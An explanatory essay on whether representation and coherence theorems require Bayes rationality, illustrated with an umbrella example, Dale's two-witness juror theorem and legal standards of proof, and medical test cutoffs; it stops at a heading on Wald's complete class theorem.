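# Do coherence and representation theorems require an agent to be Bayes rational?

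## What the theorems say and what it means to be Bayes rational

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of belief and choice under uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have since used it both to describe how agents choose and to judge how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that makes choices, usually a person but sometimes an animal, a firm or a machine. The theory's ideal agent is Bayes rational, which means that its degrees of belief behave like probabilities, it revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility.

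Much of the theory's authority comes from representation theorems. Each one proves that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities under which those choices are the best available. Whether this means that any agent with orderly choices is Bayes rational depends on exactly what the theorems prove and how much an observer of the agent can see.

### An umbrella and a chance of rain

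Suppose someone going for a walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Decision theorists call taking it and leaving it acts, and they call each way the weather might turn out, which the walker can't control, a state of the world. An act and a state together give an outcome. The outcomes in the table below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The utilities, which are numbers for how much the walker wants each outcome, are invented.

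| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | Very comfortable walk (10) | Miserable wet walk (0) |
| Take the umbrella | Comfortable walk (7) | Comfortable walk (7) |

The walker also has a credence in rain, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Say it is 0.2. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the credence in the state that would bring it. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which beats 7, so the umbrella stays at home. For any credence p in rain, leaving it is worth 10(1 − p), and that falls to 7 when p is 0.3. Maximizing expected utility therefore amounts, in this case, to a threshold rule: take the umbrella exactly when the probability of rain reaches 0.3. (At 0.3 itself the two acts tie, and the walker can break the tie either way.)

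Now the walker looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. Suppose the walker thinks that clouds like these come before 90% of wet walks and 30% of dry ones. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in rain should equal the old credence in rain given clouds:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

That is past the threshold, so the walker takes the umbrella. A clear sky would have pushed the credence down to about 0.03.

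Preference is harder to define than the other notions. Many economists define it by which option the agent would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement about which option is more desirable, and that judgement explains the choice. An observer can at best see what the agent chooses, so the natural starting point is the agent's disposition, meaning what it would choose in each situation it might face, whatever goes on inside it.

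### Three requirements that come apart

The walker met three requirements, and a person can fail any one of them while meeting the other two. Someone with credence 0.2 in rain and 0.9 in no rain breaks the probability axioms, because the two credences must add up to 1. Someone who sees the clouds and stays at 0.2 has not updated, even though their credences satisfy the axioms and they may maximize expected utility with them. And someone can arrive at 0.43 but leave without the umbrella, even though taking it would maximize expected utility.

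The arguments for the three requirements are also separate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives one sure-loss argument for probabilistic credences and another for conditionalization, and both have critics. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that weakening the axioms in one way leaves the agent with a consistent probability function but no utility function whose expectation it maximizes, while weakening them in another way leaves a utility function without the probabilities. Other axioms yield both functions for an agent that maximizes something other than expected utility.

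The best-known theorems support updating less than the other parts of Bayes rationality, because they concern preferences held at a single time. Some support comes instead from a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that an agent who maximizes expected utility and plans to conditionalize never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. For the walker, acting without looking outside has an expected utility of 8, while looking first and then choosing has one of 8.54. Some philosophers count Good's result in favour of conditionalization, though the proof assumes that rule.

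### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the model for most later results in 1944. The objects of choice in their theorem are lotteries, which give outcomes with known chances. Nobody's credences come into it, then, and the theorem bears only on the maximizing part of Bayes rationality. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
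- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: replacing part of A and an equal part of B with the same chance of some third lottery does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected u is at least as high as the second's. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

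An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the first two axioms because any two numbers are comparable and their order is transitive. A little algebra gives the other axioms. The converse is proved by building u out of the preferences. We assign the miserable walk a utility of 0 and the very comfortable walk a utility of 10. By continuity, the walker finds some gamble between these two exactly as good as a comfortable walk under an umbrella. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the very comfortable walk, the comfortable walk gets a utility of 7. Independence then lets us replace any outcome in a lottery with the gamble that matches it. Given a technical assumption about lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, every lottery reduces to a gamble between the best walk and the worst. The walker prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of the best walk, and ten times that chance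 is the lottery's expected utility.

The axioms rule out some common preferences. In the best-known example, due to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, option 1 pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66, while option 2 pays $2,400 for certain. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people prefer option 2 in the first choice and option 1 in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

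The theorem shows that a suitable u exists for any agent that satisfies the axioms. It doesn't show that the agent computes u or has anything in its head that corresponds to it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the analogy of a cash machine, which one can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. The theorem applies whether the walker multiplied and added or just has a habit of grabbing the umbrella when the sky is dark, as long as the habit gives the same choices.

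### Representation theorems and coherence theorems

Losses don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an agent violates the independence axiom, their theorem implies only that no utility function exists whose expected value represents the agent's preferences. The same is true of Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

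A coherence theorem would prove that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one to which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Two kinds of argument are supposed to establish this penalty. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as individually fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. For example, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and returns exactly $1. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent's preferences lead it to accept, that leaves the agent with what it started with, minus some money.

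A representation theorem connects the axioms to expected utility, while a coherence argument is meant to give the agent a reason to obey them. People often confuse the two because they concern the same axioms. Proving a representation theorem does not show that the agent has a reason to obey the axioms, and it is disputed whether any theorem establishes a penalty for violating each one.

### Three readings of a representation theorem

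Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms of some theorem. What has anyone learned about it?

The least ambitious answer is that the agent behaves as if it had certain credences and utilities, which compactly summarise its dispositions. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this view behaviouristic and says economists typically hold it, whereas philosophers typically take credences and utilities to be psychologically real. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, observes that researchers have been able to apply decision theory to animals, plants, machines and groups because the behaviouristic reading assumes very little psychology. Some philosophers also defend this reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should understand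 preference behaviourally.

A bolder reading, which Ramsey had in mind, uses the theorem to measure an agent's beliefs and desires from their choices. If someone wants a prize and does not care whether they win it on heads or on tails, Ramsey infers that their credence in heads is 0.5. He infers other credences and the strength of desires from more elaborate choices. But moving from the numbers in the theorem to the agent's actual beliefs requires a premise that the theorem does not contain. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires, even given the theorems.

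On the normative reading, the theorem shows what rationality requires. Bradley sets out the usual argument. Rationality demands that preferences obey the axioms, apart from a few that are only there to make the mathematics work. Preferences that obey them can be represented by probabilities and utilities. So rationality demands degrees of belief that are probabilities and degrees of desire that are utilities. A critic can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion by denying that the function P gives the agent's degrees of belief. Bradley concedes this, and thinks the argument can only persuade people who already share some assumptions about how belief, desire and choice are related. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the normative reading tacitly relies on the measuring one, and that both fail. They seem right about the dependence. The axioms guarantee that the agent maximizes expected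 utility relative to some pair of probability and utility functions. If those functions have nothing to do with what the agent believes and wants, it is hard to see why the agent would deserve credit for doing so.

The as-if reading is much weaker than the other two, so evidence can settle it without settling them. It can also be so easy to satisfy that it is empty, depending on the observer.

### What the observer sees and what the observer holds fixed

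If an observer learns only what the walker would do under clouds and under a clear sky, there are four possible dispositions: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only under clouds, or take it only under a clear sky. Even the last, which looks perverse, is rationalizable, meaning that at least one pair of probabilities and utilities makes it optimal. The walker may believe that clear mornings turn wet, or may share everyone's view of clouds and love getting soaked. An observer who holds neither the probabilities nor the utilities fixed can explain all four dispositions as Bayes rational, so the claim that the walker is Bayes rational then rules out no behaviour.

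If the observer holds fixed the utilities in the table and the walker's belief that clouds are more common before rain, then clouds can never leave the walker less confident of rain than a clear sky would. A walker who takes the umbrella under a clear sky must therefore also take it under clouds. This rules out the perverse disposition and gives the hypothesis its first testable constraint. If the observer also knows the exact figures, 90% and 30%, they can infer something about the walker's beliefs from behaviour. A walker who takes the umbrella only under clouds must have begun with a credence in rain of between 1/8 and 3/4. To narrow that range, the observer would need to see more choices, at other stakes or after other evidence.

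The description of the outcomes has to stay fixed too. Allais's choosers violate independence only if winning nothing is the same outcome in both choices. If we count the regret of having turned down a certain $2,400 as part of the outcome, the conflict disappears, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. More generally, Buchak points out that no agent can ever fail to maximize expected utility if outcomes may differ in every detail, including which alternative the agent turned down, and the theorist can fill in the preferences that no real choice could reveal.

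The same holds outside toy examples. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, considers a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, regardless of what they say, and proves that this juror meets a standard definition of a Bayesian juror.

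## A juror who convicts when guilt seems probable enough

Lawyers have argued for half a century about whether Bayesian reasoning belongs in a criminal trial, and Dale's example of the two-witness juror is part of that argument. Critics call such reasoning "trial by mathematics", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) credits to a 1971 article by the law professor Laurence Tribe. According to Dale, Tribe held that much probabilistic reasoning in court violates the presumption of innocence. Using probability theory to analyse trials remains a minority approach among legal scholars.

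### Presuming innocence with a number

The Supreme Court of Connecticut raised the same worry in a sexual assault case. A DNA expert had testified that the test results were 3,496 times as likely if the defendant was the father of a fetus as if a random man was. That number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The expert assumed odds of 1 to 1 before the test, got 3,496 to 1 after it, and told the jury that the probability of paternity was 99.97%.

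In *State v. Skipper*, Callahan (1994) objected for a unanimous court that the prosecution had to prove intercourse but had relied on a calculation that assumed an even chance of it. Any other starting figure above zero would also have made jurors suppose, before hearing all the evidence, that there was some probability of guilt. If the presumption of innocence puts that probability at zero, Bayes' theorem is useless, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. The court ordered a new trial.

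The multiplication is right, but a prior of zero is a strange way to interpret the presumption of innocence. A juror with that prior is certain the defendant is innocent and couldn't convict even after watching a film of the crime. If the prior is above zero, evidence can raise it. A juror who started at 1 in 1,000 would reach about 78% after this DNA test. According to Dale, the court confused what a juror believes with what a juror would decide. A juror can think from the start that the defendant may be guilty and still refuse to convict until someone has testified.

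Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, took the Bayesian side. Then chief judge of a federal appeals court, he used Bayes' theorem to evaluate the rules of evidence, though he did not want anyone to teach it to juries. He reported that judges who put a number on proof beyond a reasonable doubt generally put it between 0.75 and 0.90. He also wanted fact-finders to begin from even odds, to prevent bias. The even odds can't be an estimate of how many defendants are guilty, since elsewhere in the article he imagines prosecutors so selective that 99% of defendants are. Posner thought an open mind wasn't enough, because if two jurors respond to the evidence in the same way, the one who began more suspicious will end more suspicious.

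Dale defines a Bayesian threshold juror as one who has a prior, conditionalizes on all the trial testimony, and convicts exactly when the resulting credence in guilt is at least θ, a fixed number between 0.5 and 1. In Posner's version, the juror also starts the trial with a credence of 0.5 in guilt.

### The utilities behind a threshold

The walker's threshold for taking the umbrella came from known utilities, but the definition of a threshold juror includes no utilities. Dale addresses this with a result about belief. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) imagines an agent who cares only about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. She gains R for each true belief, loses W for each false one, and scores nothing for a proposition she doesn't believe. If her credence in a proposition is p, believing it has an expected score of Rp − W(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p > W/(R + W). With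 R = 1 and W = 9, she should believe any proposition in which her credence is above 0.9.

To apply this to a juror, we count convicting as believing the defendant is guilty, and acquitting as lacking that belief rather than as believing the defendant is innocent. If acquitting counted as believing in innocence, and the same R and W applied, its expected score would be R(1 − p) − Wp, and the threshold would be one half whatever R and W were. Dale's interpretation would have this unwanted result because it requires the juror to believe either guilt or innocence.

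It is more natural to put utilities on the four ways a trial can end, as Dale does in an appendix. Suppose they are these:

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 1 | −8 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 |

With credence p in guilt, convicting has an expected utility of p − 8(1 − p), or 9p − 8. Acquitting has one of 1 − p. The two are equal when 10p = 9, so the juror should convict when guilt is at least 0.9 probable. (Dale's juror breaks the tie by convicting.) In general,

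θ = a / (a + b)

where a is how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict them, and b is how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit them. Here a is 9 and b is 1. Only their ratio matters, so an observer who discovered a juror's threshold would still not know the four utilities. Dale adds that the ratio surely differs from crime to crime, in which case a juror who uses one threshold for every crime does not maximize social benefit.

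### Any verdicts will do

To find out what the definition rules out, Dale describes jurors only by what they perceive and what verdict they give. A transcript is all the testimony a juror has perceived by the end of a trial, where "testimony" covers everything from a witness's statement to their body language. A juror's disposition is a function f that assigns a verdict, convict or acquit, to each possible transcript.

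The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every transcript is consistent with both guilt and innocence. If Alice testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the juror observes only that she said so, and she may be lying or mistaken. Apart from rare exceptions, such as a murder trial in which the supposed victim takes the stand, each transcript corresponds to two possible worlds, one where the defendant is guilty and one where they aren't.

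Dale then imposes two conditions. The juror acquits if nobody testifies, which is the least that the presumption of innocence could require, and convicts on at least one transcript. The theorem is that for any such disposition, and any threshold θ between 0.5 and 1, some prior with an even chance of guilt makes the juror a Bayesian threshold juror. The proof constructs such a prior. Let n_C be the number of transcripts on which the juror convicts and n_A the number on which they acquit. By the two conditions, neither is zero.

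1. Divide a total probability of 1 equally among the convicting transcripts, and give a fraction θ of each share to guilt. Each convicting transcript then has probability θ/n_C with guilt and (1 − θ)/n_C with innocence. Under this function, which we can call P_C, the overall probability of guilt is θ.
2. Do the same for the acquitting transcripts with the fractions reversed, so that each has probability (1 − θ)/n_A with guilt and θ/n_A with innocence. Under this function, P_A, the overall probability of guilt is 1 − θ.
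3. Mix the two functions, with weight α on P_C and 1 − α on P_A, and choose α to give even odds: αθ + (1 − α)(1 − θ) = 1/2.
4. Conditionalize the mixture on a transcript. The weights and the counts cancel, which leaves a credence in guilt of θ if the transcript is a convicting one and 1 − θ if it is an acquitting one. Since 1 − θ is below θ, the threshold rule gives the juror's own verdict every time.

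Dale observes that some α between 0 and 1 must solve the equation in step 3. The equation simplifies to α(2θ − 1) = (2θ − 1)/2, so α is one half for every juror and every threshold. We can picture the prior as flipping a fair coin to choose between the convicting and the acquitting transcripts, then drawing one at random from the chosen group.

If there are two possible testimonies, the threshold is 0.9, and the juror convicts exactly when both witnesses testify, then n_C is 1, n_A is 3, and the prior is as follows.

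| Transcript | Probability with guilt | Probability with innocence | Final credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody testifies | 1/60 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Acquit |
| Only the first witness | 1/60 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Acquit |
| Only the second witness | 1/60 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Acquit |
| Both witnesses | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 | Convict |

Each column of probabilities adds up to 0.5, so the juror starts from even odds. After both witnesses testify, the juror's credence in guilt is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

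The table leaves out what the witnesses say, but adding it changes very little. If each witness can stay silent, accuse the defendant or give the defendant an alibi, there are nine possible transcripts, and both witnesses speak in four of them. The same recipe gives each of those four a probability of 0.1125 with guilt and 0.0125 with innocence. In one of the four, both witnesses give the defendant an alibi, and the juror becomes 90% confident of guilt and convicts. These credences are odd, and perhaps the juror thinks that mainly guilty defendants arrange two alibis, but they obey the probability axioms and the juror has conditionalized correctly. The juror isn't closed-minded either, since no transcript makes them certain of guilt or innocence.

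The proof is short because no two transcripts can occur in the same possible world. The juror's conclusion from one transcript therefore doesn't constrain their conclusion from another, except that all the conclusions together must average out to the prior.

### Before the trial and after a silent one

An even-odds prior constrains the juror's dispositions only through that averaging condition, and the constraint is very weak. With two possible testimonies there are four transcripts and so sixteen dispositions. Dale's theorem covers the seven that acquit on the empty transcript and convict on some other. But the proof never uses the empty transcript, so it works for any juror who convicts on some transcript and acquits on another, which is true of fourteen dispositions. It is easy to add the juror who never convicts, because if testimony has no bearing on guilt, the credence stays at 0.5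 and never reaches the threshold.

That leaves the juror who convicts on every transcript. This juror must end the trial with a credence of at least θ, however it goes. A credence before the trial is the probability-weighted average of the possible credences after it, so this juror can't have started at 0.5. For any finite number of testimonies, a prior of 0.5 rules out only this disposition.

One of the fourteen is a juror who convicts when nobody testifies and acquits when anybody does. We can rationalize those verdicts by giving the empty transcript a probability of 0.45 with guilt and 0.05 with innocence, and dividing the rest as before. Dale writes that Posner's even odds at least guarantee that no juror convicts without evidence, but they don't guarantee this in Dale's own model.

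The mistake is to treat the juror's credence in guilt before the trial as the same as the credence after a trial with no testimony. The two-witness juror's credence is 0.5 before the trial and 0.1 if the trial ends without any testimony. The juror had expected to hear at least one witness with probability 5/6, and thinks silence is nine times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if the defendant is guilty, so silence is evidence of innocence. A different juror may take silence as evidence of guilt.

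Posner also draws an inference from missing evidence in a civil case. A bus hits someone on a road where Company A owns 51% of the buses and Company B owns the rest. The victim sues A and offers that percentage as the only evidence. Starting from even odds, 51% would be just enough to win, yet almost no lawyer thinks the victim should win. Posner replies that the victim may have investigated and found that the bus was B's, so the lack of other evidence puts the probability that it was A's well below 51%.

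So a juror's credence in guilt before the trial doesn't guarantee an acquittal when nobody testifies, unless that credence is zero. Guaranteeing it requires a direct condition that the juror's credence after hearing no testimony be below the conviction threshold θ.

### Trying to rule out the two-witness juror

The obvious response is to restrict the prior further, and Dale considers several ways to do so. One is to treat all possible culprits alike, so that if somebody in Manhattan committed the crime, each resident gets the same small probability. Suppose a witness says that the culprit has brown eyes. If the witness is certainly right, the juror can rule out everyone without brown eyes and divide the probability equally among the rest. But if the witness may be wrong, the testimony rules nobody out. To update on it, the juror needs to know how likely the witness was to say this for each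 possible culprit, and the equal probabilities don't supply that.

Dale is right about this, and spreading the probability more finely doesn't help. If we give equal probability to every combination of a transcript with guilt or innocence, each transcript leaves the credence in guilt at one half, and the juror never convicts. That assignment excludes the two-witness juror, but it also excludes every juror who learns from testimony.

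Another proposal is that priors should be objective. The best-known rule of this type is the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle: roughly, if your evidence establishes that the chance of something is x, your credence in it should be x. Dale objects that a trial never provides such evidence, because a juror learns at most that an expert put the chance at x. In *State v. Spann*, a New Jersey paternity case, an expert started with a 50% probability that the defendant was the father, reached 96.55%, and called the figure objective. Defence counsel pointed out that the expert would have given the same figure even if the defendant had been out of the country when the child was conceived.

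Dale also argues that letting jurors take an expert's figure as the true probability would contradict the assumption that testimony is consistent with both guilt and innocence. That is true only if the figure is 0% or 100%, because a 96.55% probability of guilt leaves innocence possible. The better objection is that experts make mistakes, and a juror can't learn from the Principal Principle how often they do. A rule that fixed the likelihood ratio of each testimony would exclude much more, but someone would have to know the ratios.

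The last proposal is to limit how far a single testimony can move the juror. Suppose no testimony may multiply the credence in guilt by more than 1 + γ. Starting from 0.5, a juror who goes to the limit each time has a credence of 0.5(1 + γ)^m after m testimonies. So there can still be jurors who convict on any m testimonies, whatever their content, as long as

m > log(2θ) / log(1 + γ)

With θ at 0.9 and γ at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.45, so two testimonies are enough. The juror in the table already obeys this limit, since the first witness raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second raises it to 0.9. If γ is only 0.1, it takes seven testimonies, but then a defendant's confession on the stand can't convince a juror. Unlike the even-odds prior, this limit does constrain jurors, but capping the size of each step doesn't address the problem with the two-witness juror, who is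 indifferent to what the witnesses say.

### What demanding Bayes rationality would gain

Dale concludes that demanding that jurors be Bayes rational is harmless but unnecessary, since nobody can tell a Bayesian threshold juror from another juror by their dispositions. This is correct for an observer who knows only the final verdicts, at a single threshold, and may attribute any prior to the juror. It fails if the observer learns more. Someone who recorded the juror's leanings during the trial, or asked for a verdict under the civil standard of proof as well as the criminal one, might well find a pattern that no Bayesian could produce.

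The conclusion is also meant to weaken the anti-Bayesians' position, because nobody could enforce a ban on Bayesian reasoning by looking at verdicts. That is true, but it does little to undermine Callahan's ruling, which kept an expert's percentage out of the trial, since anyone in the courtroom can tell whether an expert has stated a percentage.

A juror can also discover, by thinking about it, a mistake that nobody else could discover from the verdicts. Suppose a juror believes that witnesses come forward just as often when the defendant is innocent, but convicts whenever two of them do. These verdicts are rationalizable, but only by a prior that this juror doesn't have. If the juror starts at even odds, two witnesses leave the probability of guilt at 0.5. Convicting then has an expected utility of −3.5 on the scale above, and acquitting has one of 0.5. So the demand for Bayes rationality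 does constrain jurors, provided that they have credences apart from their verdicts.

Easwaran, for one, does not grant that proviso. He takes plain belief to be the real state of mind and treats the probability function as a device for summarizing a pattern of beliefs. If one function fits the pattern, infinitely many usually do. The same is true of a juror's verdicts. The two-witness juror's verdicts fit a prior of 0.5, but they also fit a prior of 0.1 if we assume that the transcript with both witnesses is rarer. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which prior the juror started with, or whether the juror had one.

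### The case for a Bayesian fact-finder

Defenders of Bayesian fact-finding can accept the theorem because they want to advise judges and jurors, and their advice can specify utilities and a prior. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, supplies both. He assumes that a judge has only two aims, to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment, so correct verdicts have no disutility. A wrongful acquittal has a disutility of 1, and a wrongful conviction has a disutility of s, which is greater than 1 and grows with the severity of the punishment. The judge should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds s/(s + 1). If a wrongful conviction for murder is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, this threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

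The prior also has to be specified, because small differences in it can decide a case. Günther gives an example with a conviction threshold of 0.9. The evidence has a probability of 0.7 if the defendant is guilty, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.1 overall. A prior of 0.13 then leads to a final credence in guilt of 0.91 and a conviction, while a prior of 0.12 leads to 0.84 and an acquittal. Basing the prior on statistics about similar people doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since there are many ways to choose who counts as similar.

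Günther's solution is to read the presumption of innocence as a prior probability of guilt of 1 − θ. More serious crimes have a higher threshold θ, and so a lower prior. Since conviction requires the odds of guilt to rise from (1 − θ)/θ to more than θ/(1 − θ), the likelihood ratio of the whole evidence has to exceed θ²/(1 − θ)². At a threshold of 0.9, it has to exceed 81. If the juror started from Posner's even odds, which Günther rejects, it would only have to exceed 9.

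This is a definite standard, and a judge with sensible views about witnesses could follow it, but it doesn't exclude the two-witness juror. The juror could assign the transcript with both witnesses a joint probability of 0.045 with guilt and 0.005 with innocence, and divide the rest among the other transcripts so that guilt has a prior of 0.1. The likelihood ratio of two witnesses is then 81. Under Günther's standard, the juror acquits when the credence only equals the threshold, but a tiny increase in the ratio is enough to convict. A lower prior makes the juror regard incriminating transcripts as rarer, but it doesn't limit which transcripts can be incriminating. Günther says that Bayesian decision theory puts no constraints on credences beyond the probability axioms and the rule for updating.

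Günther's utilities give awkward results for lesser crimes. He counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity, so the maximum Dutch sentence for shoplifting, four years and a fine, gives a conviction threshold of about 0.57. With his prior, a judge could then convict on evidence that is less than twice as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Günther calls the figures a proof of concept and leaves the right measure of severity to later work, but a linear scale is clearly unsuitable.

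Some critics think the search for the right prior is misconceived. Laudan argues in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* that presuming innocence means accepting that no proof has been seen yet, and doesn't require jurors to believe that the defendant is innocent, which they could hardly do at will. He cites a standard instruction to presume innocence until the jury is satisfied that the government has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the instruction were about belief, jurors would have to remain confident of innocence as the evidence piled up and then suddenly abandon that confidence. A reader replied to Laudan that a Bayesian can leave the prior alone and account for the whole burden of proof in the losses assigned to wrong verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the juror convicts only when the probability of guilt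 is above 0.99. Dale's condition on the empty transcript fits Laudan's view too, since it concerns only the verdict.

### Doubt from every reasonable starting point

Even a high threshold can lead a juror to convict on statistics alone. Suppose 10,000 people attend a show and only one of them bought a ticket. The probability that any given attendee sneaked in is 99.99%, so a juror with a threshold of 0.99 would convict all 10,000 on that figure. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the audience is large enough. Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, takes this as one reason to give up the fixed threshold while keeping credences and conditionalization.

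On his account, jurors should convict only if the trial evidence would establish guilt beyond doubt from every prior they would regard as reasonable, including those they think mistaken. Suppose a juror trusts doctors and a doctor's testimony has convinced them of guilt. The juror should acquit if someone with slightly less trust in doctors would still have doubts, but can convict if only a believer in some wild conspiracy would. In the case of the show, somebody could reasonably have started out confident that this defendant would never sneak in, and learning that nearly everyone else did would hardly change their mind.

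This also explains what is wrong with the two-witness juror. It is reasonable to think witnesses come forward about as often whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the juror thinks this and starts with even odds, the probability of guilt is still 0.5 after two people speak, so the juror should acquit.

Whether the account rules out any verdicts depends on who decides which priors are reasonable. Abrams allows that the jurors themselves may decide. In that case the two-witness juror can count the prior in the table as the only reasonable one, and every disposition covered by Dale's theorem is permissible again. But Abrams also allows the law to require jurors to include a prior that presumes innocence, whatever they think of it. If the law also required a prior under which the number of witnesses alone has no bearing on guilt, a juror who convicted because two witnesses had testified would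 break the rule, and the transcript and verdict would be enough to prove it.

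## A tester who knows how likely each signal is

The two-witness juror can pass for a Bayesian because nobody has established how often two witnesses come forward when a defendant is guilty and when one is innocent. An observer has less freedom with medical tests, because a laboratory can run a test on thousands of people whose condition doctors already know and publish how likely each result is.

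Suppose a test for some illness gives a low, middle or high reading, with these probabilities:

| Reading | If ill | If healthy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

A doctor sees one of three possible readings and then either treats the patient or doesn't. There are eight possible dispositions, because the doctor can choose either action for each reading.

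### From a threshold to a cutoff

A doctor with threshold θ treats when the credence in illness is at least θ, which is the same as the odds of illness being at least θ/(1 − θ). Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the doctor treats exactly when

likelihood ratio ≥ (θ / (1 − θ)) / prior odds

With a threshold of 0.9 and even prior odds, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 9. No single reading has a ratio that high, so this doctor never treats after just one test. Two independent high readings would be enough, since their combined ratio is 36. A doctor with the same threshold but an initial credence of 0.75 in illness has prior odds of 3 to 1 and a cutoff of 3, and so treats only after a high reading.

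Changing the prior moves the cutoff but can't change the order of the readings. A Bayes rational doctor who accepts the table and treats on one reading must also treat on every reading with a higher ratio. Only four of the eight dispositions meet this condition: never treat, treat on high, treat on middle and high, and always treat. A test with more readings rules out a larger share of dispositions. With ten readings, all with different ratios, only 11 of the 1,024 dispositions have a cutoff.

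Some legal scholars write standards of proof as cutoffs on the likelihood ratio. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, argues that this makes it easier to compare the rules courts use with the best possible ones. Sullivan (2019) sets the cutoff at 1 for an ordinary civil case and at 10 or more for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, without asking the fact-finder for a prior. For a Bayesian who starts at even odds, a cutoff of 10 is equivalent to requiring a probability of at least 10/11.

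With other priors the cutoff can be much higher. Posner imagines a bystander who testifies to seeing X shoot Y. The bystander would say so with probability 0.8 if X did it and 0.1 if X didn't, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 2, the testimony raises them to 4 to 1. A juror who demands odds of 9 to 1 needs a ratio of 18, so the testimony isn't enough to convict.

### Treating only on the middle reading

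The other four dispositions have a defect that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Suppose that leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 1, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have no loss. These losses give the threshold of 0.9. We can then calculate each disposition's average loss among ill patients and among healthy ones.

| Treat on | Average loss if ill | Average loss if healthy | Priors for illness that make it best |
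|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Middle and high | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| Every reading | 0 | 9 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 2.7 | None |
| Low | 0.9 | 5.4 | None |
| Low and middle | 0.6 | 8.1 | None |
| Low and high | 0.3 | 6.3 | None |

Treating only on the middle reading catches 30% of the ill and needlessly treats 30% of the healthy, which is no better than ignoring the test and treating 30% of patients at random. Treating only on the high reading catches 60% of the ill and needlessly treats 10% of the healthy. It does better whether the patient is ill or healthy, so it dominates treating only on the middle reading. It also dominates treating only on a low reading and treating on a low or middle reading. Treating on a middle or high reading dominates treating on a low or high reading.

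A doctor who treats only on the middle reading might still be Bayes rational, if they falsely believed that middle readings come mostly from ill people. Their rule would still be dominated, because domination depends on the real frequencies, not on the doctor's beliefs.

### Wald's complete class theorem

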